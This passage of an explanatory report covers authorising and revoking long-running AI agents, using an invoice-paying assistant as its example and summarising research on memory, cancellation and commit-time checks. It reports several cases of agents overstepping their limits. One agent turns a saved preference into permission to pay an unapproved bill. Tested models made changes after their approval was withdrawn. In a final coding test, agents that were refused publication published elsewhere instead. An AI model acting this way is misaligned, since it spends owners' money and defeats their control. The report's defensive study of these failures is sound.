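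Closing permissions early can also keep an agent from finishing its task. Across 42 further combinations of task and model, PORTICO completed 31, while the version that never revoked permissions completed all 42. Some contracts closed access too soon or had no trusted way to reopen it, and sometimes the agent didn't ask again. The owner could have the same trouble if the assistant loses access to the delivery notes after matching an invoice and the supplier then sends a corrected bill. PORTICO's tests also handled only one request at a time. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that ending authority doesn't by itself stop work already dispatched.

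### Does a grant survive a change in the agent?

Even if the purpose of a grant stays the same, the agent using it may not. Over a year, the owner's assistant might get a new language model, save lessons from past invoices or gain a connection to payroll. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* calls the question of whether the old grant still holds "authorization continuity". In its model, a grant fixes three things at the start:

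- a ceiling, *B*, which is the full set of effects the agent could ever be allowed to have under the grant;
- the part of *B* that is active at first;
- a "transition envelope", which lists the kinds of change that the grant can survive.

The software may later propose a different set of active permissions, *P*<sup>prop</sup>, but the agent gets only the part of it that lies inside the ceiling:

*P*<sub>t</sub> = *P*<sub>t</sub><sup>prop</sup> ∩ *B*

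Active authority can always shrink, but it can grow only if the evidence meets conditions set in the grant. A change outside the envelope suspends the whole grant before the next protected action, even if that action is small and inside *B*. For example, if the vendor switches to another model in August and the owner's envelope doesn't include that switch, a routine €180 payment has to wait. This precaution is reasonable because Laddha and colleagues found that models differ in which of two conflicting instructions they follow.

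The paper proves that changes in the agent can't take it beyond the ceiling. An action's real effects must be among those the monitoring software has identified, and these must be among the active permissions, which must lie inside *B*. The proof assumes that every protected action passes through the monitor, that the monitor never underestimates an action's effects, and that the agent can't tamper with it. The proof doesn't show that the action is what the owner wanted.

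The paper also sorts the changes that can make a grant stale into six overlapping classes:

| What changes | Example for the invoice assistant |
|---|---|
| How the agent chooses actions | A new model, or a rule saved in memory |
| What it can reach | A connection to payroll |
| Who does the work | A new sub-agent that handles disputes |
| The stage of the task | A move from matching invoices to paying them |
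| What it trusts | An account number from an email, saved as a supplier's real one |
| The safeguards | Someone switches off logging or loosens the approval rule |

When an agent moves from matching to paying, the agent itself doesn't change, but its mistakes become harder to undo. A system that checked only for new tools would miss the move.

Months of correct payments might justify activating more of the authority within *B*, but that record can't extend the agent's authority beyond *B*, because the agent helped to produce it and benefits from it. Only the owner can do that, by issuing a new grant. The formal version of the model limits the number of protected actions instead of setting a deadline, although a real system could use both, according to the paper.

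The paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how often harmless changes would suspend a grant. If every change counted, correcting a spelling mistake in the assistant's instructions could stop payments. The envelope is meant to prevent this, but few owners could tell which model updates matter, so most would probably need a default from the vendor.

### Raising authority slowly and cutting it quickly

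Authority can also rise and fall by degrees. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, simulated a rule that raises an agent's authority slowly and cuts it quickly. The rule calculates a readiness score from trust (*T*), stability (*S*) and risk (*R*), each between 0 and 1:

*g* = 0.5*T* + 0.3*S* − 0.2*R*

The score corresponds to one of six levels of authority, from 0 to 5. To move up a level, the agent must score at least 0.05 above the top of its current level three times in a row. If the score drops by more than 0.10 between two readings, the agent's authority falls at once to the level the new score supports.

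The researchers generated 100 artificial histories of 100 readings each, in which conditions got worse from reading 40 and began to recover at reading 60. They compared the rule with a symmetric one that needed three readings in a row to move authority in either direction. The table shows the average number of readings, out of the 20 before recovery began, at which the agent had more authority than its score supported.

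| Conditions got worse over | Slow to raise, quick to cut | Symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 reading | 0.81 | 9.79 |
| 5 readings | 18.92 | 10.12 |
| 10 readings | 18.15 | 10.28 |
| 20 readings | 15.89 | 9.85 |

The quick rule works very well when conditions collapse suddenly but badly when they decline gradually, because it responds only to how fast the score falls, not to how low it is. If the score drops from 0.60 to 0.30 in one step, authority falls from level 3 to level 1. If the same drop is spread over ten readings, at 0.03 each, no single fall exceeds 0.10 and the agent stays at level 3. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger based on the score itself, but they haven't tested it. Their study used no real agent, and the levels didn't correspond to actual permissions.

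The failure follows from the rule's logic, so it would affect any real system that used the rule unchanged. The invoice assistant could get worse in the same way if suppliers gradually changed their bill formats and it matched a few more bills wrongly each month. Comparing each month only with the one before might never raise an alarm, so at a review the owner should compare the assistant's error rate with the rate she accepted when she wrote the policy.

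### A person who gradually loses the ability to revoke

Authority that lasts "until I revoke it" depends on the person who granted it remaining able to revoke it, and that ability can also decline gradually. For example, a man in his seventies might set up an agent to pay his household bills and then develop dementia over several years. There may be no particular day on which he loses the ability to supervise the agent, and its credentials will stay valid throughout.

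Bucci and colleagues want software to take the person's condition into account each time the agent acts. They describe five states:

| State of the person | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Normal | Follow current instructions and accept new ones |
| Temporarily unavailable, as on holiday | Continue under the earlier instructions |
| Impaired: present, but not fully able to confirm or change instructions | Take only the actions he authorised in advance for this state, and hold any new instructions |
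| Unresponsive | Act under the authority of a person he named beforehand |
| Permanently incapacitated, after a qualified determination | Act under the person with legal authority, guided by his earlier wishes |

The draft borrows partly from legal arrangements such as durable powers of attorney. These establish who takes over, but the agent's software can't use them to determine when to switch.

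Making the agent's authority expire unless he renews it would only partly protect this man. If he stops responding, the authority ends, which is safer than letting it run forever. But his rent and heating payments would also stop unless someone else had authority to continue them. And while he is impaired, he may keep tapping "renew" without understanding what he is renewing. For someone in his position, naming a trusted person in advance would be more useful than a shorter renewal period.

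His state would be hard to determine reliably. The draft suggests signs such as whether he is present, how he responds and whether his behaviour has changed. But people also behave differently when they travel, grieve or change their minds, and a wrong judgement would take away a capable person's control of his own money. If the software put all new instructions on hold, that might include his instruction to stop. It would be safer to let him pause or narrow the agent's authority in any state, with exceptions for essential bills, and to require a check only before widening it. The draft leaves open who should decide which state he is in.

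### How often should the owner have to renew?

The owner can renew the policy herself, but she may not read it carefully every time. Surapani and colleagues warn that people who are asked to reauthorise too often get tired and choose options such as "remember my approval". Frequent checks can therefore lead to the long-lasting grants they were supposed to prevent. Bucci and colleagues think it is rational for people to grant broad authority to stop the interruptions, and they blame systems that require the same confirmation for trivial and serious actions.

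In Yan's experiment, people approved much of the overreach they were asked about, which supports part of this concern. But the experiment covered a single simulated day, so it can't show whether people approve more automatically after months of use. It also didn't test renewals, which come less often and give people more to look at.

For the invoice policy, the owner can avoid most of the fatigue by making fewer decisions that each cover more payments. If a typical invoice is €180, the monthly cap covers 16 of them, so approving each one could mean 192 decisions a year. Monthly renewal needs 12 decisions and puts at most €3,000 at risk between reviews. Quarterly renewal needs four and puts up to €9,000 at risk. If two suppliers change their bank details during the year and each change triggers a suspension, quarterly renewal would require six decisions, two of them prompted by a specific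 reason to look.

Quarterly renewal is probably enough if the firm can afford to lose €9,000; otherwise, it should renew monthly or lower the cap. The renewal screen should show what the assistant paid since the last review, any new suppliers or accounts, and the invoices it couldn't match, because an owner who saw only a "renew" button would have little reason to think before clicking it.

The assistant should also warn her before the grant ends. If she doesn't respond, it could lose the authority to pay but keep matching invoices and preparing payments, provided she agreed to this in the original policy. The bills would be ready for her when she came back, although some might be late.

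## What remains after an interaction, and can it authorise later actions?

If the owner lets her invoice policy expire on 30 September, the assistant's authority to pay ends with it. But the firm still has the assistant's chats and notes, a list of unmatched bills, perhaps a working bank token, and a mailbox rule that starts the assistant whenever an invoice arrives. Any of these could affect what the assistant does in October, though few could authorise it to act.

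| What survives | Invoice example | Can it license a later action? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | The June chat about Weber's discount | No, though it may contain evidence of a grant |
| Preferences | "The owner usually pays this supplier early" | No, it only informs |
| Learned procedures | A saved routine for matching bills to orders | No, it covers how to act, not whether to |
| Open tasks | Two March invoices still unpaid | Only while the original request still authorises the work |
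| Permissions | The invoice policy and its limits | Yes, within its scope and until it ends |
| Credentials | The bank token | No, it only makes a payment possible |
| Triggers | The mailbox rule | No, it only supplies the occasion |
| Commitments to outsiders | An email promising Weber payment by 15 October | No, though it gives the firm a reason to pay |
| Audit records | A receipt for a €520 payment the owner approved in August | No, it only shows what she permitted then |

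A credential is easy to mistake for a permission because the bank acts on it. The promise to Weber poses a different problem because it falls due after the policy has ended. Even if the firm owes the money, someone with authority has to order the payment.

### Six kinds of persistence

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, distinguish six kinds of persistence in AI agents. Each can continue when the others have ended:

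- **Interaction:** the chat stays open over lunch with the whole conversation in it, but the assistant keeps no notes and its bank access has expired.
- **Task:** a saved list of two unpaid invoices lets a new session resume the job on Monday, although nobody kept the chat that produced the list.
- **Episodic memory:** a note that Weber once billed twice for a delivery survives after the job and the token have ended.
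- **Skill:** the assistant keeps a script for matching bills to orders, although it has no bills to match.
- **Environment:** a payment stays in Weber's account even if the firm deletes the assistant and all its files.
- **Authority:** the owner deletes every chat and note, but the bank token still works.

In the last case, the owner could easily think, wrongly, that clearing the assistant's memory also ended its access.

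Agents in simulated worlds have shown some of these kinds of persistence without having any authority. Generative Agents (2023) gave 25 characters in a Sims-like town memories, reflections and daily plans. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saved working code as skills it could reuse. Zhu and Cai point out that neither memories nor skills give an agent legitimate authority to keep acting. Their term "authority persistence" covers both credentials and permission, though these can end at different times, as the bank token and the policy can.

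### Six questions about a stored record

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents whose behaviour depends on what they have kept from earlier interactions. It defines an agent as always-on if it carries such state from one run to the next, even if it runs only once a day, so an assistant that works only on request can qualify too. The definition excludes an agent that runs continuously but wipes everything between requests.

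They describe each stored item as a record with eight parts:

*s* = ⟨*v*, *a*, *c*, *m*, *p*, *r*, *k*, *τ*⟩

Here *v* is the content and *τ* is the time. The six parts between them are the survey's axes, and each holds the answer to a question about the record. Suppose on 3 June the owner told the assistant to pay a Weber bill at once to get a 2% discount, and the assistant saved the note "the owner usually pays this supplier early". A complete record would include the following answers.

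| Axis | Question | Answer for this note |
|---|---|---|
| Authority (*a*) | What permits the record to influence an action? | The owner's remark, which at most lets it affect when the assistant pays a bill it may already pay |
| Scope (*c*) | Which users, tasks, tools and times does it apply to? | This firm's invoices from Weber, while the discount lasts |
| Mutability (*m*) | Can someone revise, replace or lock it, or does it fade? | The owner can change it at any time |
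| Provenance (*p*) | Where did it come from, and what has happened to it since? | One remark on 3 June, which the model reworded |
| Recoverability (*r*) | Can someone trace and undo the decisions it influenced? | Only if the payment records refer to the note, and Weber may not return the money |
| Actionability (*k*) | Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act? | A preference |

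According to Ding and colleagues, most memory systems explicitly store only the content of a memory. If such a system stores the sentence "the owner usually pays this supplier early", the record doesn't show that "usually" is based on one occasion.

The survey also names five invariants, which are properties that should hold however the system changes its records:

- **Authority monotonicity:** a record may influence an action only under a current authority, which can narrow but never silently widen. If the owner stops payments to Weber, the note can't restart them.
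- **Scope non-expansion:** no change to a record may silently widen its scope. Merging this note with others mustn't produce "the owner pays suppliers early".
- **Provenance preservation:** a shortened record must keep enough of its origin for someone to check and correct it.
- **Deletion propagation:** deleting a record must also remove what it contributed to summaries, search indexes and other copies.
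- **Rollback traceability:** every action must keep a link to the records behind it. If the note is wrong, the firm can then find the payments that went out early because of it.

Deleting a memory may not remove everything connected to it. Ding and colleagues cite a test of whether a change to one memory carries through to the entries that depend on it. Systems scored only 3%. They also note that ChatGPT users can delete saved memories but must delete chats, files and data in connected apps separately. The owner could delete the note about Weber and still have the June chat from which the assistant wrote it.

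The survey uses "authority" to mean any influence on an action, not just permission. The note may have authority to influence the payment date but not to permit the payment. A system that records only whether the assistant "may use" the note would not capture this difference.

### How a preference comes to work as permission

The note about Weber could turn into something like a permission through ordinary use:

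1. On 3 June, the owner approves a €300 payment to Weber and asks the assistant to send it that day because of the discount.
2. The assistant saves "the owner usually pays this supplier early". The note leaves out the discount, the amount and the fact that she approved the payment.
3. A few weeks later, the software condenses its notes, and this one becomes "pay Weber promptly, no need to check".
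4. In August, Weber sends a €450 bill that matches no order. The policy doesn't cover it, but the model finds the note, reads it as the owner's instruction and sends the money. The token is valid, so the bank accepts the payment.

The assistant dropped the reason for the owner's remark, then turned a description of what she did into an instruction, and finally used that instruction in place of her approval, though nobody had granted a new permission. On its own, each change might look like reasonable tidying.

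*When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) uses the term "unintended long-term state poisoning" for cases where an agent turns a passing request, or a preference that applied to one situation, into a permanent default. The paper identifies three effects: the agent asks for confirmation less often, uses more tools or more powerful ones, and gradually bypasses safety checks. This can happen without an attacker. In an example from Ding and colleagues, signs that a user likes fast checkout accumulate over many conversations until the agent treats that preference as permission to skip confirmation on a purchase.

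Users may not notice, because they seldom write these records themselves. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 memory entries from real use, which found that the system had created 96% of them silently and without the user's authorisation. Text planted by an outsider can also remain in memory and influence an action long after the conversation that introduced it.

The owner can check whether a note is serving as permission by asking whether the assistant could still make the payment if she deleted the note. It could still pay the €180 bill in July, because the policy covers that bill and the note affects only whether the money goes out today or on the due date. It couldn't pay the unmatched August bill, so in that case the note is serving as permission. The payment software should therefore look for permission only in the policy and the owner's own approvals, never in the assistant's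 memory.

This check wouldn't prevent every bad payment that a note can cause. If the firm is short of cash, paying Weber three weeks early may be a mistake even though the policy allows it. Ding and colleagues similarly argue that authorisation systems can limit what an agent may do but don't help if a bad memory leads it to choose the wrong permitted action.

The owner may still want the assistant to learn from her habits. If she has approved ten early payments to Weber, the assistant could suggest a new rule, as Yan suggests software could do, but the rule would become a permission only if she agreed to it.

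### How much research deals with authority

Ding and colleagues collected 435 works, mostly from 2023 to 2026, and recorded which of the six axes and which operations on stored state each one dealt with. Only 72 dealt with authority, the fewest for any axis. The most, 160, dealt with mutability, and 153 dealt with provenance. 269 works dealt with retrieving stored state and 200 with writing it, but only 27 offered any way to roll back decisions that depended on it.

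The survey isn't a census. The researchers searched specifically for work on authority, deletion and rollback, so their counts probably overstate how common such work is in research on agents. A second coder labelled 236 of the works without seeing the first set of labels, and agreement was 0.82 for the operations and 0.74 for the axes. The labels show only that a work dealt with a subject, not that it solved any of the problems involved.

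Some of the seventy-two works describe strong controls, such as Zhu and Wang's certificates. Ding and colleagues find that such systems control the tool call or the credential but almost never the memory that led the agent to make the call. In the Weber example, a payment gateway could block the August payment, but the misleading note would still be there for the next run.

### Testing whether memory systems keep track of authority

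The survey includes a small pilot test that scores how a system manages its records instead of how well it answers questions. In one episode, a user saves a billing address, and the system restarts and receives the same entry again. A collaborator then proposes a different address, and the user asks the system to delete hers. An ordinary memory test might check only the final address, but the pilot also checks whether the deleted address survives anywhere and whether each change had valid permission.

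The researchers ran seven systems through nine such patterns. They fed in the events one at a time, without the fields that would give away the correct outcome, and then asked neutral questions about the result. They scored the answers with fixed rules, not a language model. There were 15 obligations, such as reporting the current permission after a revocation or recording a deletion, and 41 checks for failures such as revealing deleted data.

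| System | Obligations met | Failure checks passed | All checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that follows the test's rules directly | 15 of 15 | 41 of 41 | 92 of 92 |
| No memory | 0 of 15 | 41 of 41 | 77 of 92 |
| Three systems that store the full text of events | 7 of 15 each | 40 of 41 each | 83 of 92 each |
| Store of extracted facts, modelled on Mem0 | 4 of 15 | 38 of 41 | 77 of 92 |
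| Mem0, a software package for agent memory | 3 of 15 | 36 of 41 | 73 of 92 |

The system with no memory shows why Ding and colleagues report obligations separately. It keeps nothing, so it can't leak anything, and it passes more checks overall than Mem0 even though it meets no obligations.

The three full-text systems found stored text in different ways but met the same obligations. They could usually tell that someone had deleted a value, but they failed to report the current permission, block a task whose permission had ended, point out a conflict or log a rollback. The systems that extracted facts did worse, probably because they turned each event into a short statement and lost its permission and source. The owner's June remark changed in a similar way when it became the note about Weber.

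The full-text result held up in further tests. With four small open models, the version that put every event in the prompt met between four and seven obligations. It averaged 6.6 over five runs with random variation. In three longer episodes based on tasks such as a customer refund, the rule-following program met all nine obligations, the full-text systems met four, and the extracted-fact store met two.

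But these results can't show that memory software in general fails in this way. The test rewards systems for keeping particular fields, and the winning program was written to keep them, so its perfect score shows only that a system can meet the obligations. All the memory systems in the main comparison used the same 7-billion-parameter model, and the largest of the four models in the follow-up test had 8 billion parameters. A stronger model might work out the current permission when every event is in its prompt. Ding and colleagues also haven't rerun the test with the missing fields added to the extracted-fact store, which would show whether the problem is the missing fields or the extraction itself.

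### Remembering a restriction without a reminder

Before her holiday, the owner might tell the assistant in a chat, "Don't pay Weber until I'm back." If that instruction is stored only in memory, it has no effect unless the assistant remembers it when a Weber bill arrives, and the bill won't mention it.

Psychologists call this prospective memory, as opposed to recalling something in answer to a question. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests it in language models with scenarios from everyday assistance and professional work. Each scenario has a matching version that asks for the information directly, which helps separate a failure to remember from a failure to act at the right time. The benchmark also includes cases where the model should bring up the stored constraint and similar cases where it shouldn't. More reasoning significantly improved recall, but models could develop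 an "always-remind" habit. An assistant with that habit might catch the Weber bill but also question many bills the owner would happily pay.

According to Ding and colleagues, the same benchmark shows that models are much worse at unprompted recall than at answering a direct question, and that unprompted recall gets much worse as the context grows. They add that the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can tell a trigger it may still act on from one whose authority has lapsed. A model could score well by remembering every scheduled payment, including those the owner had cancelled.

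An agent that remembers a restriction may still violate it. According to research the survey cites, agents violated users' earlier corrections most of the time, even when they had recalled them. A note in memory is therefore a poor way to forbid a payment as well as to permit one, and the owner's ban on paying Weber belongs in the policy, where the payment software can enforce it.

### What a goal and a standing policy need to keep

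To clear the March invoices, the assistant needs a list of the seven bills, a record of which ones it has paid, and how much of the €4,000 is left. It needs these only until the job ends, but losing them halfway through could be expensive. If the system crashes on Wednesday just after sending the fourth payment, the assistant may restart from a state saved before that payment and pay the supplier twice.

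Ding and colleagues explain that restarted agents tend to write slightly different requests, which an outside service treats as new. Each payment can instead carry an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same after a restart. If the assistant saves the key before it sends the payment, and the bank supports such keys, the bank can recognise the repeated request and refuse to pay again. Once the assistant has paid the last invoice, it can discard its working list and credentials. The firm keeps the payment records in its accounts.

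The standing policy needs more, because nobody will restate anything before the next run. The system has to keep:

- the current version of the policy, including any bans;
- the approved suppliers and their known bank accounts;
- the month's running total;
- the invoices it has already paid, so that it doesn't pay a second copy in September;
- the bills waiting for the owner's decision;
- the trigger, and a way to obtain a credential for the next run.

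None of this has to be in the language model's memory. Ordinary accounting software can hold the totals and the list of paid invoices, and the assistant can look them up. The assistant could also work without the chats and preferences, but it would then pay Weber on the due date and miss the discount.

Old records also pose different risks in the two cases. Ding and colleagues observe that an agent resumed by its user must check whether anything carried over from the last session still authorises the next action. A scheduled agent must decide whether to act on its stored state at all. An owner who returns to the March invoices after a day's break may notice that the assistant is using an old supplier list, but nobody is there to notice if the standing policy uses the same list at two in the morning.

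### Should the assistant forget everything?

If the assistant wiped all its state after every job, the note about Weber could never become an instruction, and deleted data couldn't reappear from an old summary. A full reset automatically satisfies all five invariants. It also makes the agent easier to check, since only the current instructions and permissions can affect what it does.

Ding and colleagues take seriously the objection that much stored state is disposable and may not justify elaborate controls, so they limit their recommendations to state that a system keeps and that has real consequences. They also cite studies in which agents designed to learn from experience eventually did worse than agents with no memory, so forgetting doesn't always make an assistant less capable.

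A full reset would nevertheless make the standing policy less safe. Without the running total, the assistant could spend €3,000 several times in a month. It might also pay a second copy of an invoice or violate the ban on Weber, because a reset removes restrictions along with mistaken permissions. The reset wouldn't cancel the bank token or recover a payment, since both are outside the assistant.

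For this firm, the best arrangement is probably to start each run with a fresh conversation and no notes from earlier chats, and to keep the policy, totals and payment records in separate software that the model can't rewrite. The owner would have to repeat a few preferences or add them to the policy herself. That is a small inconvenience when the assistant is paying routine bills, but it would be a larger one if the assistant were helping her write to customers, because their histories and tastes matter to that work. Keeping notes makes more sense in that case, as long as the assistant can't treat them as permission to send anything.

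## How is authority withdrawn from work already under way?

The owner cancels her invoice policy at 17:00 on a Friday in August. A €410 payment to Weber is waiting in the payment software's queue. The bank has reserved €280 for another supplier, Novak, but hasn't sent it yet. A scheduled job will look for new invoices at 09:00 on Monday.

Cancelling a task sends a program a request to stop working but doesn't revoke the authority behind the work. The owner wants to do both, but none of the usual measures is guaranteed to stop all three items.

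| Measure | Weber's payment, in the queue | Novak's payment, reserved at the bank | Monday's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the assistant's current task | Can still go out, because the queue has already accepted it | Can still go out | Still runs |
| End the assistant's process | Can still go out if another program empties the queue | Can still go out | Still runs, because the scheduler starts a new process |
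| Revoke the bank token | Stops if the payment needs that token | Can still go out if the bank doesn't check the token again | Runs, but can't pay unless it can get another token |
| Withdraw the policy | Stops if the payment software rereads the policy before sending | Can still go out unless the bank asks the firm again | Runs, but can't pay if the software rereads the policy |

RFC 7009, the OAuth standard for revoking tokens, lets a program ask the authorisation server to invalidate a particular token. According to *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, work can still continue after that in several ways. A service may have stored the result of an earlier check and keep accepting the token for a while. If the assistant exchanged the token for a second one, the second may still work. And if the bank has already accepted Novak's payment, it may have no reason to check the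 token again.

### Cancellation is only a request

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI applications call outside tools. *Cancellation* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), part of the 28 July revision, covers how single requests are cancelled. A server that receives a cancellation should stop processing and free its resources, but it may ignore the message if it has already finished or has no way to cancel that request. The server should not respond to a cancelled request, and the client should ignore any response that still arrives. This is a drawback for payments, because the ignored response might confirm that the money went out.

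The July revision also moved longer jobs to an extension, as Model Context Protocol (2026) had announced. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the server must acknowledge a request to cancel, but it "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still show as "working" after the acknowledgement, and it may finish normally. The client may delete its records of the task as soon as it sends the request, without checking how the task ended. Software that moves money should keep those records and continue checking the task until it ends.

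A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol for agents that pass tasks to one another. *Airlock* (2026), which compares the stop controls of several agent systems, reports that A2A 1.0 guarantees only an attempt to cancel a task. The protocol has no command to cancel all tasks at once, so an operator has to list them and cancel each one. Google Cloud tells developers that if an agent supports cancelling, they should expect no more updates about an A2A task once they cancel it. The agent may still be working on the task after the updates stop.

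These protocols guarantee so little for good reason, since a job may finish before the server receives the message to stop it.

Cancellation can also fail within a single program. In the Model Context Protocol's official Ruby toolkit, cancelling doesn't forcibly end a tool's code, so a long-running tool has to keep checking whether it should stop. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six agent frameworks (toolkits for building agents), using small programs without a language model. In all six, an action could take effect after the run showed as cancelled. The same happened in Temporal, an engine designed to keep long jobs running through crashes, when a tool didn't check in with the engine regularly. A tool that did check in stopped properly. These tests show that late effects are possible but don't measure how often they happen.

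### Retiring a grant step by step

If a cancelled task can still pay someone, the owner needs another way to find out whether her old policy can cause any more payments. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* proposes a protocol for this. It aims to establish "quiescence", meaning that a retired grant has no remaining way to authorise a new effect at any of the services covered. For the owner's policy, it would work like this:

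1. A central ledger records that the policy has retired. This is the "cut". From then on, nobody can use the policy to issue a new token, delegate a new task or widen an existing permission. The ledger also fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already on their way between them.
2. The software finds everything that still relies on the policy, which includes Weber's payment, Novak's reservation, Monday's job and the bank token.
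3. Each service sets up a barrier. The payment software, the bank and the scheduler each refuse any action under the old policy that reaches them after their own barrier is in place.
4. Each service accounts for what it accepted earlier. If the bank gave its final acceptance to Novak's payment at 17:01 and set up its barrier at 17:02, the payment stands. But the bank must issue a receipt for it and confirm that it can't lead to another payment.
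5. The services account for everything in transit. Each message has a unique identifier and needs exactly one recorded ending: the recipient accepted it, refused it at the barrier or let it expire.
6. Each service signs a report, and a verifier combines the reports into a verdict.

The cut can't replace the barriers, because it only changes the ledger. The payment software may have had permission to send Weber's payment before 17:00, and the bank will accept that payment until it has its own barrier. Each service also keeps its own order of events, so nobody has to decide whether 17:01 on the bank's clock came before 17:01 on the ledger's.

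The fifth step covers messages in transit, which local checks would miss. The payment software could send Weber's payment and then report an empty queue. The bank could report that nothing had arrived, and receive the payment a moment later. Both reports would be true, but the payment would still go through. Comparing the number of messages sent and received wouldn't be reliable either, because one missing message and one duplicate would cancel out.

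There are three possible verdicts:

- **Quiescent:** every barrier is in place, and the reports account for every item and message.
- **Not quiescent:** the evidence shows that something can still act under the old policy, such as Monday's job.
- **Indeterminate:** the verifier knows of nothing still active, but some evidence is missing or contradictory. For example, the bank hasn't answered.

If Monday's job is still active and the bank hasn't answered, the verdict is "not quiescent", because the active job is enough to settle it. A verdict other than "quiescent" doesn't become "quiescent" just because time has passed.

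"Quiescent" is also narrower than "stopped". Novak may still receive the €280 that the bank had already accepted, and the assistant may continue work it has other authority to do.

### A worker with two grants

In the paper's main counterexample, a remote worker serves two grants, A and B. Under grant A, an agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with a provider. Someone then shuts down the work under A. The controlling software receives a successful reply to its cancellation, revokes the original token and detects that the local process has ended. All three observations are correct, but the queue has already accepted the message, so the worker can still turn the reservation into a real effect.

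Cutting off everything below grant A, including the worker, can also stop valid work that the worker is doing under grant B. Suppose the firm's payment agent handles invoices under the owner's policy and pays the rent under a separate policy from the other director. If cancelling the invoice policy shut down the agent, the rent would go unpaid, although nobody had withdrawn permission to pay it.

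Cutting off everything below A can also leave some actions unstopped. Weber's payment may already be with another company that isn't on the firm's list of agents and tasks, and shutting down the firm's payment agent wouldn't recall the payment.

Leaving the payment agent alone is also unsafe, because it could send Weber's payment after the invoice policy had ended. The firm might mistake this for valid work because the agent still has permission to pay the rent. The protocol therefore checks which grant each piece of work relies on. Work can move from one grant to another only if the second is current and sufficient by itself. The software must make a fresh authorisation decision, keep the operation unchanged and record the move on a single-use receipt. The rent payment continues because it always relied on the rent policy, but Weber's payment can't move to that policy because it covers only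 rent.

Some work may need both grants. If the firm required both directors to agree to a payment, either director could end the authority for it by withdrawing permission. A record that listed A and B only as "related grants" wouldn't show whether both were needed or either was enough.

### What the protocol's tests show

The researchers tested a working version of the ledger and barriers on 17 cases, with a separate program acting as the worker. In the main comparison, they scheduled the same action each time and varied only how they tried to stop it.

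| What the researchers did | Cases | What happened to the late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task and received an acknowledgement | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Retired the grant but set up no barrier | 1 | Accepted |
| Retired the grant and set up a barrier | 2 | Refused in both |
| Did the same, then restarted the system or used a program with outdated information | 2 | Refused in both |

The other ten cases included missing barriers, messages in transit, work with two grants and attempts to reuse a certificate. All 17 had the outcome the researchers had registered. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 records. It also rejected all 44 altered records, even though the researchers had recalculated the codes that would normally reveal tampering.

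The central comparison is useful because it shows that the barrier is what stops a late action. But the researchers programmed the worker to attempt the action after acknowledging the cancellation, so the two failures don't measure how often workers do this in practice. The 17 matches show that the software follows its own rules in the cases its makers chose.

The tests involved no real provider and moved no money, so they can't show that a bank would be able or willing to set up such a barrier, or how long it would take. They also can't show that a firm would manage to list every service its agent had used. The paper proves that a "quiescent" verdict is never false under its assumptions, but one of them is that this list is complete. If the owner left out a second payment account, the proof wouldn't apply.

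### Checking permission at the moment of payment

A service can prevent many late actions without an inventory of everything under way if it checks permission at the last possible moment. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, calls this commit-time authorisation. The commit point is the last moment at which the system can withhold an effect. At that point, at least one complete and current justification must authorise exactly what the service is about to do. It has five parts, which for Weber's payment would be:

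- a live grant, meaning that the owner hasn't withdrawn her permission;
- the facts on which that permission depends, such as the current version of the order;
- any steps that have to come first, such as confirmation of delivery;
- a match between the payment she permitted and this one, including the amount and account;
- permission for this particular run of the assistant to continue.

All five parts have to belong to the same justification. Suppose the owner approves Weber's €410 payment based on version 7 of an order. The order changes, she approves the payment again based on version 8, and then she withdraws the second approval. The first approval is still live, and version 8 is still the current order. Software that checked separately for a live approval and a current order would let the payment through, although no live approval covers a payment based on version 8.

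The check and the payment must also happen in one indivisible step. If the bank checked the owner's permission at 16:59:59 and paid at 17:00:01, she could revoke it in between and the money would still go out.

Real agents have had flaws of this kind. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 published security advisories, all for flaws that the developers had since fixed. In 12, an approval didn't cover what the agent went on to do. In the other five, an approval survived a change that should have ended it. In one of those five, OpenClaw could run a queued action after someone had tightened the policy. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they don't show how common the problem is across products.

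Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents would notice on their own that a permission had been withdrawn. Five models worked through 18 tasks. Each prompt let the agent make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through a task, the test software withdrew the approval or changed something the approval depended on. Some agents received no signal, some received a notice, and some had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorised change when the service itself didn't check.

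| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

(The figures for Fable leave out runs in which its provider refused to answer.)

The results in the first column are partly due to the design, because an agent that received no signal often had no way to discover the change. But in 14 of the 36 runs, the agent could have found out by rereading the relevant record. The four models with complete figures still made unauthorised changes in 8 to 13 of those 14 runs.

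Notices worked very well for the three strongest models. A status tool helped much less, because most models seldom used it after the change. GPT did so in 34 of its 36 runs, and Sonnet in only 12. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with notices, the notice came too late because Qwen had already sent the change together with its preparatory step.

When the service made the check itself, it blocked every unauthorised change. That result was certain in advance because the service and the scoring used the same rule, but the agents' response to a refusal was less certain. In a separate coding test, GPT, Fable and Sonnet tried to publish software after losing permission without being told. The service refused, and in 11 of 12 runs the agent published to a test site instead, which a separate grant in its instructions allowed.

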